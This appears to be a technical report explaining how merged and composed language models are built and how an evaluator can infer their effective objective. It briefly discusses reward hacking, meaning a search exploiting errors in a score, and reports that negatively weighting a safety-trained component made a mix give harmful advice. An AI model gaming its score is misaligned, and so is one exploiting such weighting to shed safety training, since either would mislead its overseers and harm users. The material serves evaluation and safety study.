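# How to find out what a merged or composed AI model is optimizing

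## What are merged and composed models?

A merged model is a single neural network made by doing arithmetic on the numbers inside several trained models. It takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. A composed model is any system built from several trained parts, merged or not. Some composed models keep the original models separate and combine their predictions as they run, while others attach several small add-ons to one large model. Developers use both merged and composed models when building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Anyone who wants to predict how such a system will behave in new situations has to work out what it is in effect optimizing.

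### Weights, fine-tuning and reward

A language model's weights are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces a response by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probability of the whole response, written π(y|x) for response y to prompt x, is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

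Developers first set a model's weights by pretraining it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example responses, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

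Training on the score alone can damage a model. It may drift into text that scores well and is useless, or lose abilities that the reward does not measure. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which fine-tuning started. *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere's technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, gives the classic form of this objective. In slightly simplified notation:

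maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

R(x, y) is the reward, E is the average over prompts and the model's responses to them, and π₀ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the fine-tuned model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the fine-tuned model often produces text that was improbable under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. A response that training has made ten times as probable contributes log 10, about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 its penalty is about 0.23 units of reward. Training only approaches the maximum of this objective, but a model trained this way at least has a recorded objective.

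Subtracting the reference model's weights (θ₀) from the fine-tuned model's weights (θ), number by number, gives the task vector, τ = θ − θ₀. It records every change that fine-tuning made to the weights. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small models for finance and the Thai language, treats a fine-tuned model as base weights plus an update that a particular training objective induced.

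Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, produces such an update in compact form. The developer freezes the reference model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each chosen weight matrix W. Adding their product to W gives W + BA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the inner dimension of the product (its rank) is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The resulting file, called a LoRA adapter, is small enough to share and swap easily, and many adapters can use the same copy of a large model.

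### How developers combine them

The components of a combination are the fine-tuned models or adapters that go into it. The simplest merge averages their weights position by position. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) credits Wortsman and colleagues with the 2022 "model soup" framework, which has two recipes. A uniform soup averages every available model. A greedy soup starts with one model and adds each further candidate only if the new average does better on held-out data. Developers can also give the components unequal mixing weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on that sum to 1. Because all the components share the reference model θ₀, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their task vectors and adding the result to θ₀: θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ and so on.

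Task arithmetic uses the same formula but doesn't require the mixing weights to sum to 1, so a developer can add two task vectors at full strength. The developer can also amplify or weaken a single component to correct an imbalance, as *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained on several tasks, points out. A negative mixing weight subtracts a task vector. To make a model less toxic, a developer can fine-tune a copy on toxic text and subtract that copy's task vector. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) offers a reason why such sums work. Under standard assumptions, a task vector behaves like a gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the weights. If two tasks are each trained for a single step from the same starting weights, adding their updates is exactly equivalent to a step on the sum of their losses. Over a long training run, the match is only approximate.

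Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between two weight vectors where averaging follows a straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), on models that rank search results, gives the formula:

slerp(θ₁, θ₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Ω is the angle between the two vectors, and t, between 0 and 1, sets how far along the arc to go. The average of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71, while their SLERP midpoint has length 1. When the angle is small, as expected after light fine-tuning from a common start, the formula gives nearly the same result as an ordinary weighted average. For more than two components, the developer merges the first two, then merges the result with the third, and so on, so the order can affect the outcome.

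Plain averaging has a weakness. If one component raised a weight and another lowered it, the changes cancel, and if only one component changed it, averaging shrinks the change. TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with both problems in three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs. At each position, add up the surviving changes. The sign of the total wins.
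3. Merge. At each position, average only the surviving changes that have the winning sign.

The developer then scales the result and adds it to the reference model. In a toy example, the reference model has three weights, all equal to 1.0, and the two components are A, with weights (1.6, 0.6, 1.1), and B, with weights (1.1, 1.8, 1.5). Trimming keeps the two largest changes in each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
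|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of A | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Task vector of B | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| A after trimming | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Merged model, plain average | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Merged model, task arithmetic at full strength | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Merged model, TIES with scale 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

At the second weight, the surviving changes add up to +0.4. Because the sum is positive, TIES discards A's change of −0.4, and the merged model gets B's value, 1.8. Plain averaging gives 1.2, a value neither component had. The two methods build different models from the same components, and nothing in the training of A or B determines which is right.

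DARE (short for "drop and rescale") sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change the same. At p = 0.5, A's task vector might become (+1.2, 0, +0.2). The idea is that fine-tuning changes are redundant, so sparser task vectors can have the same effect and conflict with each other less often. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes DARE as a preparation for other merging techniques, and *AutoMerge* (2026), which compares merging methods across several domains, tests it before both averaging and TIES.

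Output mixing doesn't change the components' weights. The system runs every component on the same text and combines their next-token probabilities, either by averaging them or by averaging their logarithms, exponentiating the results, and rescaling so that the total is 1. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, and "no" is the only other option, the first method gives "yes" 0.70 and the second gives it 0.75. The components need a common vocabulary, and the system must run all of them for every token.

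Stacking adapters is task arithmetic on a smaller scale. Applying two LoRA adapters to a weight matrix W gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, with an optional mixing weight on each product. The developer has to sum the products, because adding the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplying the sums introduces cross terms such as B₁A₂ that neither training run produced.

### Why merge, and why from a shared start

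Merging needs no training data and almost no computation. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares three ways of combining several reinforcement-learned skills in one model: merging specialists, training one model on all the domains together, and having the specialists teach a single student. In that comparison, merging took very little computation if the specialists already existed, because most of the computation goes into training them.

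The alternative to merging is joint training, in which one model is trained on all the data or rewards at once. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) calls this impractical for reinforcement learning on many tasks, because every task's environment and reward model has to run in parallel. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that when the Chinese company Meituan mixed domains in one run while developing a reasoning model, training on one domain often hurt performance on others. The company attributed this to large differences in responses between domains. Merging also let separate teams at Cohere work on separate skills at their own pace, and let the developers rebalance the finished model without retraining it. Evaluation was their bottleneck, because they tracked 500 metrics and each candidate merge had to generate answers for them.

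Merged models often perform poorly. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) cites this weak performance as a reason to look for other ways of combining specialists. *Behavior Knowledge Merge* attributes part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which changes relatively few weights, and different ones for each task. Averaging then shrinks each specialist's changes because the other specialists left those weights unchanged, much as the toy average cut B's change to the third weight from 0.5 to 0.3.

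Weight merging also normally requires components that descend from the same model. They need the same architecture so that their weights can be combined position by position, but that is not enough. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starts will have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes weights that do different jobs. As Song and Zheng explain, fine-tuning from a shared start largely preserves the order. It also tends to leave the components in one low-loss region, where models on a straight line between two of them are not much worse.

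Song and Zheng also bound the loss of the halfway model. It exceeds the mean of the two components' losses by at most (L/8) times the squared distance between their weights, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. If the components stayed close to a common start, that distance is small, so the merged model's loss can't rise far above the mean. But on A's task the mean includes B's loss, which may be high, so the merged model can still lose much of what A learned.

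### Which released models are merges

Developers' technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show merging at several stages of production. These reports come from developers who publish their recipes, so they can't show how common merging is across the industry.

Much of this merging happens within one stage of training, on saved copies of a model called checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes averaging three checkpoints trained on the same data in different orders for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and four for the larger versions. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA chose a merge of recent pretraining checkpoints as the base for its next stage of training. The released base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) averages the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, apply SLERP to checkpoints from a single fine-tuning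 process. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a team that tested many such merges and saw signs of small gains in German, but kept an unmerged checkpoint. In all these cases the checkpoints had the same or nearly the same training objective, and averaging mostly smooths out the noise of training.

Some merges combine specialist models. Cohere used supervised fine-tuning to train six experts, for code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, multilingual use and general long-context work. It averaged these experts, trained six reinforcement-learning experts from the result, and averaged those too. It set the mixing weights by manual search. Raising an expert's weight usually helped its own domain, but the damage to other domains was much harder to predict. Cohere had also tried SLERP and task vectors, but found no significant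 gain. Meituan merged experts in science and mathematics, code, and tool use. It scaled the task vectors to a comparable size, dropped changes at random as in DARE, and erased changes that went against the majority direction. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's self-hosted model, made by using SLERP in two stages to merge three separate reinforcement-learning runs from one checkpoint.

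Some developers train the model again after merging. Cohere did so to repair artifacts of the merge and because, it said, merging experts "does not guarantee the final model's alignment with human preferences". Meituan finished with a round of general reinforcement learning, partly to prevent any loss of safety. Other developers use the merge as the final model. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a final model merged from three checkpoints in proportions of 30, 30 and 40%. At least one of those checkpoints was already a merge of supervised and reinforcement-learned models. According to *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the final LFM2-VL-3B, a small model for images and text, is a linear merge of the candidates that scored best on an internal test suite.

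Developers choose these proportions using test scores and judgement, sometimes on weak evidence. For example, the released version of *PAN 2* (2026), a model that simulates how a scene will develop, is 70% one checkpoint and 30% a later one. Human reviewers ranked it above two equal-weight merges, but the margins were well within the statistical uncertainty. Choosing a merge by its scores applies some optimization pressure, but only by selecting among finished candidates, and the scores cover only what the developers thought to test.

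*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for office work made by merging two components. One learned long tasks, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct outcomes and for reaching them in fewer steps. The other learned shorter tasks from examples alone and had no reward function. The developers averaged the two with equal weights. The merged model beat both components on two benchmarks, fell between them on a third and scored slightly below the better one on a fourth. The developers then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Before that last stage, the merged model had no training objective of its own, although each component had one that its developers could write down. Whether a combination inherits some weighted sum of its components' rewards depends on how the developer combined them and on conditions that real merges may not meet.

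## What does it mean to say that a merged model is optimizing something?

A merged model's "objective" can mean any of four things, and these can differ within the same model. For example, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. One was good at Japanese and the other two at mathematics in English.

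The components' training rewards are the scores (or, in supervised fine-tuning, the example responses) that shaped each component. Outsiders can't fully reconstruct them here because the data behind all three components is at least partly private. The intended objective is the balance the developer has in mind, often a weighted sum such as 0.6 times one reward plus 0.4 times another. Akiba and colleagues had a looser aim, a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. The selection criterion is the score the developer uses to choose the mixing weights, here the share of 1,069 translated problems for which the last number in the answer was correct and the reasoning was in Japanese.

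The effective objective is a compact reward function that predicts the finished model's choices, including choices not used to infer it. It may match one of the other three or none of them, and some models may not have an effective objective.

### Choosing the mixing weights is a form of optimization

Whoever chooses the mixing weights can change a merged model a great deal and decide which tasks lose accuracy. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports results for a merge of image classifiers at several mixing weights, with the same weight applied to every component. Raising the weight from 0.2, the peak setting, to 0.3 improved accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 83.0% to 88.2%, but cut accuracy on types of scene from 68.3% to 62.5%. At 0.5, scene accuracy was 40 points lower than at 0.2, while house-number accuracy was 6.4 points higher.

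Developers usually set the scaling coefficient by search. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) searched values from 0 to 2 and kept the one that did best on validation data. The best value fell as the number of tasks grew, probably because more task vectors add up to a larger total change. Other methods build a criterion into the merging rule. Crisostomi describes Fisher-weighted merging, which estimates how much each weight matters to each component and weights the average accordingly.

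Evolutionary search proposes a batch of settings, builds and scores a merge for each, and draws the next batch from settings close to those that scored best. Akiba and colleagues used it to adjust two numbers for each of three components, the mixing weight and the share of the task vector to keep. After 1,000 trials, they took the merge with the best score and tested it on 250 separate problems and a suite of general Japanese tasks.

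| | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Best component on each test | 30.0 | 66.1 |
| TIES, commonly used settings | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, commonly used settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE with TIES, settings found by search | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Best mathematics result from fine-tuning one component on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |

Searching over six numbers produced a better result than ordinary training on the same problems, so it makes sense to treat the search itself as optimization pressure. The search also had side effects, including a lower score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the merged model scored 65.7 and the Japanese component scored 72.1.

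The selection criterion may only roughly measure what the developer wants. Akiba and colleagues first tried scoring merges on translated problems from a public training set, but the mathematics components had already been trained on the originals, which made the scores unreliable. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) cut the computation needed for scoring about fiftyfold by testing each candidate on a small sample and estimating the rest. Their estimate assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its components' abilities. They acknowledge that interference between components can break this assumption, and they defend the assumption only for merges that improve on their components. They also search on several tasks at once, which produces a set of merges that no other candidate beats on every task, and someone must still choose from that set. *Mergenetic*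 (2025), a software library for such searches, lets developers supply any scoring function.

A search can also exploit errors in the score. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that selecting among candidates can do this just as weight training can. If a system draws n responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score, the KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. This bound doesn't apply to evolutionary merging, because each batch depends on earlier scores. But a search over six numbers can only find behaviour that some setting of those numbers produces.

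*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, across all probabilistic policies (rules for choosing actions), this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. A merge search covers far fewer policies, so the theorem doesn't show that the search must go wrong. But the developer has no general guarantee that a higher score means a better model.

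### Every model is optimal for some reward

A merged model's probabilities can always be turned into a reward. The derivation starts from the objective in the previous section, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the model that maximizes it for a reward r:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

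Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this model is the best one, use the formula to replace r in the objective. For any model π, the objective on prompt x then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

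r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any merged model π_M has an implicit reward, defined as r_M(x, y) = β log(π_M(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). With this reward, exp(r_M/β) in the formula for the best model equals π_M/π₀. The π₀ cancels, and Z(x) is 1 because it is the sum of the merged model's probabilities, so the best model is π_M itself. A small example with three possible responses and β = 0.1 shows the arithmetic.

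| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Merged model's probability | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Implicit reward | −0.069 | +0.069 | −0.029 |

The argument requires only that both models give every response a probability above zero (full support). Language models normally do, because their output layer never assigns exactly zero to a token. The result therefore applies to a carefully tuned merge, a failed merge that produces gibberish, and a merge with random noise added to its weights. Each is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so the existence of such a reward is not evidence that a model is pursuing anything.

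The implicit reward can also be a misleading guide to behaviour. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model to tell whether a proposed route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route than for the incorrect one in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never generated a correct route. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model. If training raises that probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the implicit reward is 6.9β, but the model will still almost never produce the response.

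In further experiments on six ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a small scoring layer to the same network. The implicit rewards usually ranked responses less accurately after paraphrasing or translation, but did as well or better on new subjects. The researchers found that implicit rewards depend heavily on a response's particular tokens, so two wordings of the same answer can get quite different rewards.

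### Three tests for an effective objective

The claim that a merged model optimizes a particular reward says something about the model only if the reward passes three tests.

1. Compactness: the reward is much simpler than the model. It might be a weighted sum of a few named features, or of the components' own rewards.
2. Prediction: it predicts choices that played no part in fitting it, and does so better than simple alternatives such as the reference model's probabilities.
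3. Stability across contexts: the same reward, with the same weights, keeps predicting when the subject, language, wording or available tools change.

The implicit reward predicts the model's choices perfectly in every context, because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities. But it is not compact, because calculating it requires both the whole merged model and the reference model.

Suppose the reward "correctness, minus a small penalty per word" predicts 90% of a merged model's new choices between answers to mathematics questions. For medical questions it predicts only 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The reward is compact and predicts the mathematics choices well, but it isn't stable across subjects. An evaluator could fairly call it the model's effective objective on mathematics questions, but not its effective objective overall.

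### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Usually more than one reward passes all three tests. Researchers have known about this problem, called non-identifiability, since Ng and Russell's (2000) early work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell chose the candidate reward under which the observed behaviour most outperforms other behaviours. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a distribution over possible rewards.

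Some of the ambiguity comes from the formula for the best model. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards have the same best model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to medical questions does not change the model's behaviour. An evaluator can therefore compare rewards between responses to the same prompt, but not between prompts.

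The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because r and β appear only as the ratio r/β. A reward of 1 with β = 0.1 gives the same model as a reward of 10 with β = 1. Developers choose β when they train a component by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but a merged model has no such β, so only the relative sizes of rewards are meaningful, for example that correctness counts three times as much as brevity. The evaluator must also choose a reference model. Switching from π₀ to another model π₀′ adds β log(π₀/π₀′) to the implicit reward of every response, even though the merged model hasn't changed.

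More ambiguities arise when a model acts over many steps, as a coding agent does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One comes from reward shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. For example, a coding agent might get 1 point for reaching a state where tests exist and lose it when the task ends. The bonus and the deduction cancel (with suitable weights if later rewards count for less), so the best policy stays the same. Watching the agent write tests therefore can't show whether it is rewarded for the tests themselves or only for the working code they help it reach.

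Another ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a tool succeeds half the time, and the agent's behaviour shows that calling it is worth 0.5 on average. Success might be worth 1 and failure 0, or success might be worth −9 and failure 10. Both rewards predict the same behaviour in the original setting. But if an upgrade makes the tool succeed every time, calling it is worth 1 under the first reward and −9 under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, a reward inferred in one environment may be almost unconstrained wherever a new environment responds differently. An evaluator therefore has to test stability across contexts directly and can't infer it from a good fit in one context.

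This ambiguity doesn't matter when every remaining candidate implies the same answer to the evaluator's question. An evaluator can also learn more from a merged model's token probabilities than from its top answer alone. A policy that always takes the best action shows only which action is best, but one that just takes better actions more often also shows how much better they are.

All of these results assume that the evaluator knows how the reward leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimizes the negative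 of that reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these two pairs of reward and planner are about equally simple. Some of the simplest pairs are also uninformative, such as a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inferring human preferences, but the same problem arises in practice with merged models, because merging can damage abilities. The TIES merge in the table above answered 4.4% of the Japanese mathematics problems correctly, while one of its components answered 30% correctly. If we assumed that the merge was optimizing competently, we would conclude that its objective gave little weight to correct answers. The more natural explanation is that merging damaged the model, but its answers alone can't establish that. The implicit reward assumes competence, since it treats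 every error as exactly what the reward called for. Any claim about an effective objective needs an assumption about competence, usually that responses with a higher reward are more probable.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the prediction test into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. The evaluator proposes a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward. For each level of success that an agent could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible. The policy that best predicts the real system's actions then sets the score:

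score = max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

Here d is the action the system takes, n is the number of available actions, and π_β(d) is the probability the policy gives to that action. In this formula β measures competence, from random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity, and isn't the penalty coefficient from the earlier formulas. For several decisions in a row, the total is the sum of the terms.

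In their example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69 (the maximum for a choice between two actions), and one that moves at random scores zero. Multiplying the utility by a constant leaves the score unchanged, which removes the problem of scale. The problem of sign remains, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69.

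The method can also search a family of utility functions for the one that fits best. In a small grid world, the researchers took policies that were optimal for reaching any square in a goal region, then enlarged the region. The score for the true reward fell because more policies now succeeded by luck. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if they were pursuing a narrower goal. The utility that best predicted the behaviour therefore differed from the reward the policies were optimal for.

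MacDermott and colleagues tested only small grid worlds. They see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes, because any policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score if the utility can simply reward those choices. Scoring the model on an outcome of the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoids this problem, but the score then depends on whether the evaluator thought of the right outcome. The score can also change in new situations.

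### The case against a single objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be objective measures of goal-directedness. One of their reasons is granularity, since the same play may fit two different goals, winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They make a similar objection to methods that look for goals inside a network. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that for a mouse in a grid without cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so every way of moving counts as equally directed at the missing cheese.

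We can accept much of this criticism and still keep the idea of an effective objective, which is explicitly a claim about how well a reward fits the model's behavior. An evaluator can measure whether a stated reward predicts new choices without knowing what happens inside the model. Granularity remains a limit, because two rewards that differ only in untested situations will predict the tested choices equally well.

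A sceptic could argue that a merged model is a bundle of habits, each tied to a context. It might follow one component's training on code and another's in conversation, with nothing connecting the two. One reward can always describe such a model if it has enough clauses, such as "in code, use reward A; in conversation, use reward B". Two clauses still make a compact description. But if every new subject or phrasing needs its own clause, the reward becomes a list of the model's habits and can't be used to predict what the model will do in a context that isn't listed. The difference between optimizing one reward and having a bundle of habits is therefore a matter of degree, and an evaluator can investigate it by counting how many new clauses the reward needs as the range of prompts widens. If the reward keeps needing new clauses, a good result in one context is weak evidence about the next,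 and the evaluator has to test each context that matters.

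## When does mixing outputs optimise a weighted sum of rewards?

Output mixing has the most direct link to the components' rewards of any way to combine models. If a developer averages the logarithms of the components' probabilities for whole responses, and a few other conditions hold, the resulting model exactly optimises a weighted sum of those rewards. But the weights in that sum can differ from the mixing weights, and real systems rarely mix whole responses.

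### The exact case

Suppose two components share the reference model π₀, and each strikes the best possible balance between its own reward rᵢ and a KL penalty with coefficient βᵢ. The formula for the best model then gives:

πᵢ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/βᵢ) / Zᵢ(x)

Averaging logarithms with mixing weights w₁ and w₂ amounts to raising each probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If the weights sum to 1, the powers of π₀ combine into a single π₀:

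π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ = π₀(y|x) · exp(w₁r₁(x, y)/β₁ + w₂r₂(x, y)/β₂) / c(x)

The factor c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it drops out when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the best model for the reward (w₁/β₁)r₁ + (w₂/β₂)r₂ with a penalty coefficient of 1. Dividing both the reward and the coefficient by w₁/β₁ + w₂/β₂ leaves the model unchanged and makes the reward weights sum to 1. The same steps work for any number of components.

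Each reward therefore counts in proportion to wᵢ/βᵢ. With equal mixing weights, the reward of the component trained with the weaker penalty counts more, because that component moved further from the reference model per unit of reward.

| β₁ and β₂ | Mixing weights | Reward weights | Penalty coefficient of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 |
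| 0.05 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 |

Only the ratio of reward to penalty affects a model. So if someone mixes two downloaded models in equal parts without knowing how their developers scaled the rewards or set the penalties, they can't tell which reward counts for more.

The same algebra applies to a single component. Raising its probabilities to the power λ and the reference model's to the power 1 − λ gives the model that training with penalty β/λ would aim for, so λ = 0.5 imitates a penalty twice as strong. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, tested this on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They trained it separately at six penalty strengths and used each trained version to imitate those with stronger penalties. They compared the imitations with the versions actually trained at those strengths, using PickScore, which predicts which images people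 will prefer. Over 15 pairs, the average error was 0.00036, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. Imitating weaker penalties (λ above 1) worked for moderate values of λ but degraded the images at larger ones.

Manujith and colleagues also give a rule for mixing weights that don't sum to 1. The product must include the reference model, π₀, raised to the power of 1 minus the sum of the weights. For example, combining two components at full strength means multiplying their probabilities and dividing by π₀. Without the division, π₀ counts twice, and the mix favours text that was already probable before fine-tuning, a bias that comes from neither reward.

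### Multi-objective decoding

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the equal-penalty case into a method called multi-objective decoding. The developer trains one model per objective, and the user chooses the weights. At each step, the system adds up the models' weighted log-probabilities for each candidate token and outputs the token with the highest total. The models can differ in size and architecture as long as they share a vocabulary. The user can change the weights at any time without retraining, whereas joint training would need a new run for each choice of weights.

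The paper's main theorem shows that, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain level, the one with the highest weighted product is the one to which the reference model assigns the highest probability. The theorem covers whole responses, and the researchers approximate this by choosing token by token, which takes less computation. The paper also proves that merging the models' weights has no comparable guarantee.

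In the best-known experiment, the researchers trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, rewarding one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. They compared output mixing with averaging the three models' weights, scoring both with the same reward models. The table gives the weighted score for six of the ten combinations they tried.

| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | Output mixing | Weight averaging |
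|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

The paper's headline gain of 12.8% is the increase from 0.39 to 0.44 at equal weights. That percentage depends on where the reward scales place zero: adding 1 to every score would change no model's behaviour but would cut the gain to 3.6%. Output mixing won at seven of the ten weightings. Weight averaging won at the other three, which all gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. At equal weights, output mixing scored lower on helpfulness (0.15 against 0.49) but made up for it on the other two rewards.

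In a separate test that balanced only harmlessness and humour, output mixing did worse than joint training on the weighted reward. On a summarization task it generally did better than both joint training and weight averaging. None of these tests measured the whole objective, which also includes the KL penalty. The system always outputs the top token, so it has no sampling probabilities from which to calculate a divergence. Shi and colleagues instead gave sample responses as evidence that it stayed close to the reference model.

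The weights can also be negative. With weights of 2 and −1, the algebra above gives a reward of 2r₁ − r₂, so the system works against whatever the second component learned. In a test with one component trained for better answers and another for safer ones, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88 as the weight on the safer component fell from 0 to −4. The system also gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. Averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced one word repeated over and over. An evaluator therefore can't assume that including a safety-trained component makes a mix safe, because a negative weight on that component makes the mix more harmful.

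Later methods pursue the same aim in different ways. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that multi-objective decoding depends too heavily on the quality of its components and uses too much memory. They instead merge the weights of several value models, which estimate how well a partial response is going, and use the merged value model to steer a single merged language model. *MATO* (2026) tries to stop some objectives from dominating generation at the expense of others. It keeps a running estimate of how well the text so far meets each objective and raises the weights of the neglected ones. A fixed weighted sum can't describe this system because the weights depend on what it has already written. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) compares candidates in pairs by their rewards instead of mixing token probabilities.

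### Why mixing token by token changes the objective

The exact case requires the probability of every complete response, and there are far too many responses to list. Practical systems therefore mix the probabilities one token at a time, and rescaling them at each token changes the objective.

A small example, derived here, shows how. Two models each choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, they agree completely. After B, the first model continues with C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time, while the second does the reverse. The mixing weights are equal. The implicit reward calculation assumes a reference model that splits evenly at both steps.

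| | A | B, then C | B, then D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
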